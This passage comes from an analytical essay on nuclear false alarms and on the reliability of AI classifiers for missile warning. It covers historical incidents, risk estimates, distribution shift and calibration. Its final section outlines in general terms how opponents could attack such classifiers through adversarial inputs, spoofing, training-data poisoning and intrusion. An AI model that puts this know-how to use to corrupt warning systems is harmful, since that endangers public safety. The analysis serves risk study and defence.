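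A state may set a low alarm threshold and accept more false alarms if it fears a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear weapons before it can use them. For such a state, one missed attack could mean losing the ability to retaliate. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea loses less by waiting.

The United States had a low threshold in 1980, at least for precautionary steps. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers, had orders to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated that year's false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they wrote that the system had to be sensitive enough not to miss any launch without overloading its operators, and called this balance "a continuing problem".

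In a crisis the threshold can fall further. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on how NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, judged whether an attack was under way. In Blair's account, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. When tension was already high, an alarm from a single sensor could therefore be enough. An alarm does deserve more belief when attack is more likely, but if the fear of attack is mistaken, one false alarm may seem to confirm it. Blair also found that NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack.

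### How many false alarms there have been

Nobody has published a record of AI programs sorting nuclear from conventional missiles in war. The closest evidence comes from missile warning, where the rare event is an attack of any kind. In the US system, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to discuss unusual data. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers, and a "missile attack conference" would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater published these counts:

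| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Some of the routine conferences merely followed changes to the sensors, so not all of them count as false alarms. The 147 conferences about possible threats are a better measure. They occurred about once every four days, and none concerned a real attack. The yearly figures that Barrett and colleagues use for 1977 to 1983 range from 43 to 255 and total 999, with six threat assessments and no attack.

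Real launches were part of the US warning centre's workload. In the late 1980s it received data on up to 600 launches a year around the world, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. Even a perfect launch detector would have reported all of them, and people would still have had to judge where each missile was going and why. One of the four threat assessments in the table followed a Soviet training exercise in March 1980, in which submarine missiles were launched and the predicted impact area of one looked unusual.

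Another false alarm occurred on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and the system reported a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

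These counts have large gaps. NORAD told the senators that computers and communications equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of such failures before June 1980. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether newer sensors and software have reduced the number of false alarms.

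### Four false alarms and how officers corrected them

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Press reports said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and somehow fed its output into the live displays. NORAD never managed to reproduce the fault. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard.

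Officers had mistaken a simulation for sensor data. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they discovered the mistake when they reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither showed an attack.

Accounts differ on how readily the crews believed their screens. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says there was some scepticism from the start because US–Soviet tension was low. But the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. If so, NORAD staff took the false attack for a real one, at least for a while. Four months later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff memo *False Events*, the system mistook a simulated target for a real one during a test of a radar not yet in service, and NORAD called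 a conference.

NORAD used to test its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

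A communications fault had appeared at the command posts as a count of missiles. Within minutes, according to Hart and Goldwater, officers there had three reasons to reject the count: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensor data themselves because the satellites and one type of radar sent it to them directly rather than through NORAD.

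Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had meanwhile installed software to recognise a repeat, but the defence secretary told President Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the software did not immediately recognise this one. The chip cost 46 cents. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events were still occurring in 1985, after more than $16 million of repairs to the equipment and test procedures.

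Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly and taken only reversible steps. GAO thought US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are compatible with the facts, because officers stopped the alarm, but SAC had acted before it compared the two sets of data.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the US had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked such warnings, decided the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had probably detected sunlight. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a shallow angle to keep reflected sunlight out of its sensors, but near the equinox the sun, high clouds over Montana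 and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into them.

If reflections caused all five alarms, the later four added almost no evidence to the first. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. In terms of Bayes' theorem, a real American attack was very unlikely to produce the signal on his screen. Soviet ground radar, an independent check, would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, and it showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the following year, which made it much less likely that reflections would trigger false alarms from both satellites at once.

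Petrov's argument would be less useful in a conventional war between nuclear-armed states. If officers expected the first nuclear use to be a single missile or a handful, a warning of only a few missiles would not suggest a false alarm.

It is unclear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to an analysis published by Chatham House, the British research institute, the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. Russia can launch on warning, but according to Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory. If the Soviet Union did the same in 1983, the satellite alarm could not have caused a launch by itself.

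On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It resembled a US Trident submarine missile. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts that Russian officers feared such a missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators.

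The radar correctly detected a rocket, but its operators misidentified the type, which makes this the closest of the four cases to mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Further radar tracking corrected the error within minutes by showing that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The independent check, Norway's notice, had failed. Tracking would not have corrected the error if the rocket had been a conventional missile flying towards Russia.

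President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, thinks the briefcase scene may have been staged afterwards, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Ten years later, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Russia had still not officially disclosed the details, though its military insisted that the system had worked as intended.

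### Estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues used such incidents to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the steps that must all go wrong: a false alarm occurs, officers do not dismiss it, it reaches the country's leader, and the leader decides to launch. For each type of alarm,

expected launches per year = alarms per year × the probability of each later step, multiplied together

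Adding up the annual rates for each type gives a total rate, x. If launches occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

In Barrett and colleagues' model, decision time matters most in a crisis, when even an alarm from one sensor could reach the leader if nobody resolves it in time. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. They allow about 20 minutes for a land-based missile apparently flying towards the United States, which leaves 0.3% of alarms unresolved, and about 3 minutes for a submarine missile, which leaves 40%. They assume Russia would have practically no time to decide about a submarine missile.

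They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The results are yearly probabilities:

| | Launch possible in calm periods and crises | Launch possible only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The yearly risks in the first column range from 0.02% to 7%, which over 50 years add up to a 1% and a 97% chance of war, respectively. The absence of nuclear war does little to narrow this range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a launch is good evidence only against a yearly risk above 8%. Applying the same method to the years from 1975 to 2026 would lower that limit to about 6%.

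The model rests on several debatable assumptions: that false alarms have continued at the rate of 1977–83, that Russian warning systems and procedures resemble American ones, and that the annual probability of a US–Russian crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis is most likely 2%. The paper says this last figure may be too high. But the model also leaves out many ways a war might start, so the paper advises readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single number.

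The weakest part of the model is its estimate of what a leader would decide. For calm periods it has one case, the Norwegian rocket, which it counts as an alarm that reached Yeltsin and that he rejected. Its statistical rule converts that one refusal into an average one-in-three chance that the next leader would launch. For a crisis it has no cases, and the average is one in two. These figures represent ignorance rather than findings about leaders. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never had to decide, the case should be removed from the model, but removing it would, oddly, raise the average chance of a launch in calm periods to one in two as well.

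Other estimates do not resolve the uncertainty. Martin Hellman put the chance that deterrence between the United States and Russia fails, from any cause, at about 1% a year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he argues that engineers' methods for nuclear power and spaceflight can help with such estimates, but that applying them to nuclear deterrence needs much more research. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) mentions guesses of 0.01% and 1% a year, and some above 1%. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett present a broader model in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, with 14 scenarios, some of which include a false alarm during a conventional war.

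None of these figures is an estimate of the risk from AI classifiers. Barrett and colleagues based theirs on false warnings of a nuclear attack, mostly in peacetime, not on conventional missiles that a defender mistakes for nuclear ones. A 2016 RAND review found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Would AI do worse than the present system?

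Bayes' theorem applies equally to radars, simple computer rules and tired officers, so it is not an argument against AI in particular. The four false alarms all happened before modern AI. A new classifier should be judged by whether it would cause fewer dangerous mistakes than the existing equipment and crews.

Suppose a new program halved the false-alarm rate in the worked example to 0.5% and still caught 99% of nuclear missiles. False alarms would fall from ten to five, and the chance that an alarm was correct would rise from 9% to 17%, so most alarms would still be false.

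AI might help more as an additional check, even if it were less accurate. Suppose a program caught only 90% of nuclear missiles and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, but its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's. A missile flagged by both would have a 47% chance of being nuclear, compared with only 16% for the much more accurate sensor that repeated half of the first one's false alarms. However, both would flag only 89% of nuclear missiles. On this reasoning, supporters of AI need to show that it makes different mistakes from the present system, not just fewer.

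The historical record cannot show whether it would. The published counts do not include all the events that sensors or officers correctly ignored, so they cannot be used to calculate the crews' false-alarm rate. How often crews would miss a nuclear attack is also unknown, because they have never faced one.

Petrov is the usual example of what human judgment adds, but one good decision does not establish an error rate for people. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that Petrov knew the satellite system was new and largely untested, and Tegmark argues that a computer in his place would have followed protocol. But another officer might have followed protocol too, and a programmer could have written a rule that treated a five-missile attack as suspicious.

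Messmer shares the hope that AI could give leaders more time, but she warns that little data from nuclear crises exists to train it and that operators may not be able to see how a neural network reached its conclusion. The second problem could weaken the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers compared a processed warning with the sensor data behind it. If software combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, officers would need access to the separate feeds to repeat that check. They would also have to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

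## How accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions

The worked examples above assumed a fixed error rate, such as 1%, but a real classifier's error rate varies with the data it is given. Developers measure errors on a particular set of pictures or radar tracks, and the result holds only for data of the same kind. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new sensor, a snowfall, a new type of missile or the start of a war can cause one.

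Test scores can hide the problem, because they average over whatever conditions the test included:

overall accuracy = sum over all conditions of (share of test cases in the condition × accuracy in the condition)

Suppose a program correctly identifies 70% of objects in the desert and 30% in the jungle, and 95% of its test pictures show desert while the rest show jungle. Its overall accuracy is 68%. In a jungle war its accuracy would be 30%, and nobody could tell that from the overall score.

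### Why a new object gets an old label

A classifier with a fixed list of categories assigns one of them even to an object that belongs to none, sometimes with very high confidence. The confidence can be high because the formula given earlier for converting raw scores depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a launcher closely matches type A and gets raw scores of 10 for A and 5 each for B and C, which the formula converts to 99% for A. A second object that matches nothing on the list gets 0, −5 and −5, and the formula again gives 99% for A.

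Unusual data can also increase the gaps between the raw scores. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce 67% confidence in the first category. If an unusually strong radar echo tripled all three, the confidence would rise to 95%, even though there was no new evidence about what the object was.

Developers can add a category for unknown objects, but this requires examples of such objects, and no collection of them will be complete. Developers can also make the program give no answer when its confidence is low, which does not help when the confidence is wrongly high.

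People make similar mistakes, as Ukrainian officials did when they mistook the Oreshnik for an intercontinental missile, but they can correct a label within hours. A classifier would keep giving the wrong label until someone retrained it.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of experimental target-recognition software, one of the few public examples from a military program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. On the new data it was right about 25% of the time, though Simpson said it was "confident that it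 was right 90 percent of the time".

The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show how much of the failure the angle caused. Simpson apparently gave no sample size and no list of categories. The number of categories matters because 25% accuracy is worse than guessing between two equally common categories but ten times better than guessing among forty. The 90% could be either the software's average confidence or the share of answers it marked as certain.

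If 90 percent was the software's average confidence, its scores implied odds of 9 to 1 that it was right, when the actual odds were 1 to 3. An officer who trusted the scores would have overestimated the odds 27-fold.

The test is now five years old and is weak evidence of how accurate current software is. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. But the shortage of training images behind the failure is hard to fix. As Defense One points out, developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are hard to get.

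### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The published figures for Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, are patchy too. The military first used it in the field in December 2017, under General Shanahan, who now warns about AI and nuclear command. After a week, its software could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use in Somalia.

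Both figures could be correct. If a drone films 100 vehicles and its software marks 80 of them, along with 100 rocks and shadows, the software has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are false. An "accuracy" figure without a definition may leave out false alarms.

Maven's managers expected a distribution shift from the start. A Pentagon general told reporters that the terrain was "just different enough" from the training videos, with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, so developers had to refine the software in the first five days of a deployment (IBTimes UK). Five days is quick for drone surveillance, but software that classifies a missile arriving in 15 minutes would have to be adjusted before the war began.

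*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, though the review gives no figures for either. Long after the system reached Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres for missile launchers would produce 10,000 false detections to check.

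Small changes in conditions can also matter. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that sea spray on a drone boat's camera lens sometimes interrupted the tracking of a ship.

In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, while human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. The summary does not give the number of objects, the conditions or the time the analysts had. The time matters because faster software may find more targets in total even if it is less accurate on each picture. In nuclear warning, however, there are few objects to examine and each one matters, so accuracy on each object is more important than volume.

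Official statements since then have been more favourable but less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over Maven's image recognition in 2023. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA says Maven has "successfully aided" military commands with several "key objectives", including improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This could mean that the models have reached that level or only that they are getting closer, and NGA gives no figures or test conditions. In 2025, its director said that a team using Maven could "match and even exceed" the Iraq-war targeting cell described earlier. He was talking about efficiency (Breaking Defense, 2025), so the remark is not evidence about error rates. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically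 since 2024, but it measures performance by speed and scale.

Maven has probably improved a great deal, since AI has advanced quickly and many people now use the system and can report problems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. Such repairs depend on soldiers using the system often on objects they can check, so nobody could notice in the same way that a program had become worse at recognising a nuclear attack.

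The improvement may also be uneven. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA and a strong advocate of the technology, calls it mature and thinks institutions are the main obstacle to its use. But she distinguishes detecting a tank or truck from the finer task of telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. This requires detailed labels, which are hard to obtain and go out of date as opponents modify their equipment. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the data they need to retrain a model, and the approval process can prevent updates. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) similarly writes that drone software handles predefined categories of military equipment reasonably well, but that the best detectors that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

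Telling a nuclear missile from its conventional twin is much closer to the T-72 problem than to spotting a truck.

### Radar images from new places and new angles

Open experiments provide details that the military figures lack. Many use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radio echoes collected as the radar moves. SAR works at night and through cloud, the conditions in which a Chinese military textbook recommends moving missiles. Its pictures are unusually sensitive to viewpoint. A vehicle appears largely as a few bright points where its surfaces reflect the radar strongly, and a small change of angle can change which points dominate, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

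The standard test is MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that US military laboratories released in the late 1990s. A program learns from 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, then identifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% right, but the 2° difference makes this an easy test. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes a harder version, with test images taken at angles of up to 45° but only three types of vehicle.

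Shaya (2026) tried larger changes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which has about 97,000 images of 40 civilian vehicles in five kinds of surroundings. The table combines his results with an earlier MSTAR result that he cites.

| Images | Change between training and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 vehicles | Background removed | 98% | 33% |
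| ATRNet-STAR, 40 vehicles | New surroundings | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, one training angle | Angle differs by 15° | 83–89% | 58% |
| ATRNet-STAR, one training angle | Angle differs by 30° | 83–89% | 39% |
| ATRNet-STAR, one training angle | Angle differs by 45° | 83–89% | 26% |

Random guessing would score 10% on MSTAR and 2.5% on ATRNet-STAR, so even the worst results are well above chance. But they are far too low for any use that depends on individual labels being correct.

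To find out why accuracy fell so much in new surroundings, Shaya trained the network on pictures with the vehicle blanked out. On MSTAR, the network still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time from a narrow frame of ground around the edge of each picture. The pictures of each vehicle evidently had something in common besides the vehicle, and the network had learned to use it. Researchers have known about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004, and ATRNet-STAR has it too. With the vehicle blanked out, accuracy on ATRNet-STAR was 76% in the training surroundings (sandstone and bare soil) and 7% in the new ones (a factory, a town and woodland).

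Shaya then did the reverse and hid everything outside a square around the vehicle. In the new surroundings, this raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. The background had therefore been misleading the network. The 8-point gain suggests that the background explains only a small part of the drop, but its share may be larger, because about two-thirds of the typical "vehicle-only" picture was still ground. The square measured 80 pixels on each side, while the typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45.

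A program trained to identify nuclear-armed launchers could make the same error. If most of its training pictures of these launchers were taken near nuclear depots, it might learn to recognise the depots instead. It would still do well when tested on more pictures from the same places. In a war, it might then label a conventional launcher "nuclear" because it was parked near a depot, and miss a nuclear-armed one in a forest.

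Training on more angles did not solve the angle problem when the total number of pictures stayed the same. Accuracy depended on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. The steepest view was the hardest. A network trained at 45° scored 42% at 60° and 72% at 30°. Shaya notes that much more data at every angle might help, but he did not test this.

In his last experiment, he gave the network pictures of 30 vehicles from two angles and of the other 10 from only one, then tested it on pictures from the angle missing for those 10. An intelligence agency is in a similar position, because it has pictures of most vehicles from most angles, but not of every vehicle from every angle.

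| Difference between the two angles | Accuracy on the 10 vehicles when no vehicle has pictures at the test angle | Accuracy on the 10 when the other 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71% | 69% |
| 30° | 41% | 29% |
| 45° | 22% | 9% |

Extra training on the other vehicles made the network worse at recognising the missing ones. When the difference in training was largest, it misclassified 89.5% of their pictures as one of the 30 vehicles it had been trained on more fully. Shaya attributes this to the network using the angle itself as a clue. Its training pictures from that angle showed only those 30 vehicles, so it tended to classify anything pictured from that angle as one of them. It identified those 30 correctly 69% of the time, so a user might have thought it fairly competent.

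This result is worrying for dual-capable weapons because states show their conventional launchers in parades and exercises more readily than they show nuclear warheads being loaded. An agency could easily have a full set of pictures of the conventional version but only a few of the nuclear one. If the same effect occurred, the program would tend to misclassify nuclear launchers as conventional.

These percentages may not hold for missile launchers. ATRNet-STAR contains cars, buses and trucks, many of which look alike, and a large missile launcher may be easier to recognise. Choosing among 40 vehicles is also harder than choosing between two groups, and the only errors that matter here are mistaking a conventional launcher for a nuclear one, or the reverse. The experiments show that accuracy can collapse when conditions change, and roughly which changes matter most, but they do not provide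 an error rate for any military system.

Newer AI may also reduce the problem. Pierson argues that foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge amounts of data before anyone adapts them to a task, already cope better with new sensors and environments. Shaya tested one such model, SARATR-X, which had learned from about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8% in the new surroundings, below the 22.8% of an ordinary network that had learned from photographs, and it relied more on the background. In the dataset's official tests, SARATR-X scored slightly higher than the same type of ordinary network, but both scores were low, at 19.5% and 16.5%. One radar model, small by current standards, is weak evidence against a whole approach, but the claim that foundation models solve the problem still lacks support in radar imagery.

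### Training on simulated images

When real pictures of a weapon are scarce, developers can simulate them from a three-dimensional model. For many nuclear weapons, they would probably have to train a program on simulated pictures.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset called SAMPLE in 2019 to measure how well the method works. It pairs about 1,300 real radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same positions. A basic network trained on the simulated images identified 63.8% of the real ones.

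That test was easy. The simulations used detailed information about the actual vehicles in the real images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) calls this a "very favorable scenario" that is unlikely in military operations. The images also cover only a limited range of directions. The simulated ground was less realistic than the simulated vehicles. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), it was a uniform rough surface whose brightness and graininess differ visibly from those of real terrain.

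*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) made the test somewhat more realistic by using real images in which the vehicles were not exactly centred and by including variants of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle that differed from the simulated ones. The basic network's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 33.6%. Randomly shifting the simulated vehicles during training raised it to 38.5%, and the best combination of existing techniques raised it to 49%. According to the paper, even this test was very favourable, because three-quarters of the simulated training images came from models that matched the real vehicles.

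Simulation works better for simpler tasks. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) reports almost 90% accuracy on real radar measurements with software trained only on simulated targets. The software had to detect a vehicle but not identify its type. The developers also varied the simulated images heavily during training and made the test images by placing real vehicle images on real backgrounds.

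A program could plausibly learn from simulations to detect a launcher it had never seen, but it is much more doubtful that it could learn to tell the nuclear version from the conventional one. The developers would have to know how the two versions differ to simulate the difference, and if they were wrong, the program would learn their mistake.

### What happens to confidence

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the objects to which it gives 90% confidence, 90% of its labels should be correct. It follows that a well-calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy:

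calibration gap = average confidence − accuracy

A poorly calibrated classifier can still have a gap of zero, because overconfidence on some objects can cancel underconfidence on others, but a large gap proves poor calibration. If the figures from the 2021 Air Force test are averages, the gap was 65 percentage points.

A network's average confidence would have to fall from about 97% to 23% for it to stay calibrated in ATRNet-STAR's new surroundings. The usual training does not make this happen. Developers often adjust the confidence scores after training to match the results on a separate set of pictures, but those pictures normally come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the adjustment is right for the old surroundings. Shaya describes the errors on missing vehicles as "confident" identifications, but he reports no confidence scores, so his experiments measure only the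 fall in accuracy. The Air Force general's remark gives the only public figure for a military system's confidence after such a change, and a single remark cannot establish how common the problem is.

Calibration can also fail when the pictures look exactly as they did in training. Developers often train a program on equal numbers of each category so that it learns the rare one properly. Suppose half of the training missiles are nuclear, and the program's scores are well calibrated for that mixture. In the hypothetical war described earlier, only 1 missile in 1,000 is nuclear. Bayes' theorem then requires a correction:

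true odds = stated odds × (odds of a nuclear missile in the war ÷ odds in training)

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the missile is nuclear. The odds of a nuclear missile were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 999 in the war, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999. The chance that the missile is nuclear is therefore 0.9%, although the screen would show 90%.

Anyone who knows both mixtures can make this correction with simple arithmetic, but in a war nobody would know what share of the opponent's missiles was nuclear. No comparable formula corrects for snow, a new viewing angle or an unknown missile. To recalibrate for those, developers need correctly labelled examples from the new conditions.

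Users may not know how to treat confidence scores. Pierson writes that US intelligence agencies have little doctrine for handling these scores and uncertainty.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers run a classifier n times and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore

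upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 error-free trials, testers can say that the error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 error-free trials. If they see one error, they need about 47,000 trials in total, and if they see two, they need about 63,000. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, could fail by bad luck, since it would have a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials.

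The trials must also be independent, and pictures rarely are. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, which is why Shaya refused to divide his images at random between training and testing. If testers take m pictures of each object and the results for the same object have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is roughly

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

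If the correlation between pictures from the same missile launch is 0.5, then 30,000 pictures from 100 launches, 300 from each, provide about as much information as 200 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%, instead of the 0.01% that 30,000 independent pictures would support.

Even at the late-1980s maximum of 600 real launches a year, collecting 30,000 would take 50 years, and the sensors, missiles and software would all change in that time. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Establishing it separately for each of the 20 combinations of five terrain types and four angles would need 600,000 error-free trials.

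False alarms are the easier half of the problem, because developers can measure them in peacetime. They can run new software alongside the old for years, without connecting it to any decision, and count how often it reports an attack that is not happening. This would be valuable evidence, but a conventional war would bring damaged sensors, new types of missiles, far more launches and an opponent trying to deceive the software. If those conditions raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, the expected number of false alarms in the earlier example of 1,000 missiles would rise from ten to about a hundred.

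No recording of a nuclear missile attack exists, so for misses n is zero and the rule gives no upper bound. Test launches with dummy warheads can show whether software detects a missile, and simulated attacks can show whether it responds as its designers intended. Even 30,000 simulations without an error would put an upper bound on the error rate only for attacks that resemble the simulations.

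## How accuracy falls when an opponent interferes

Snow or an unfamiliar camera angle lowers a classifier's accuracy by accident. An opponent can lower it on purpose by choosing the conditions in which the classifier does worst. If a program does worst in the jungle, for example, an opponent who knows this can keep its launchers there. The figure that matters is then

accuracy against an opponent = lowest accuracy in any condition the opponent can create

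A clean test record offers little protection, because an opponent will try to produce cases unlike those in the test.

### Where an opponent can interfere

The simplest thing for an opponent to tamper with is the object being classified. Armies have long used nets, tunnels and inflatable decoys to deceive human observers. Against software they can also try adversarial inputs, which are objects or signals deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel them. A neural network combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so a pattern that adds a little false evidence at many of them can make it misclassify an aircraft that a person would still recognize.

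An opponent can also interfere with the signal. Jamming drowns out a radar echo or radio link with noise, while spoofing imitates a real signal. Neither technique is new. Lin (2025) recalls in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that when radar exposed bombers, air forces responded with jamming and chaff (strips that reflect radar waves). AI-based warning software could give spoofers a new target. Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that opponents or third parties might hack or spoof it.

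Poisoning means corrupting the data a classifier learns from. Someone with access to the training pictures could change their labels or add misleading pictures. Rarer categories take fewer false examples to corrupt. Ten wrong pictures make up 0.2% of a set of 5,000 pictures of conventional launchers, but 20% of a set of 50 pictures of nuclear launchers.

An opponent largely controls what foreign sensors can record, so it may not have to break into a classification system to make it less accurate. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) suggest that a state could mix fake signals into its real radio traffic so that others collect few genuine examples.

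Finally, an intruder could alter the classifier's software, its alarm threshold or the images being sent to it, or steal a copy of the program and test attacks on it in private. Isolating the classifier from the internet does not rule this out. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that reached Iran's uranium centrifuges although they were not connected to outside networks.

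*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that an intruder in a network would probably have far more destructive options than altering images. That seems right for most networks, but an intruder in a nuclear warning system might prefer a subtle change, because an obvious failure could itself look like a sign of attack.

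### Measured attacks on image recognition

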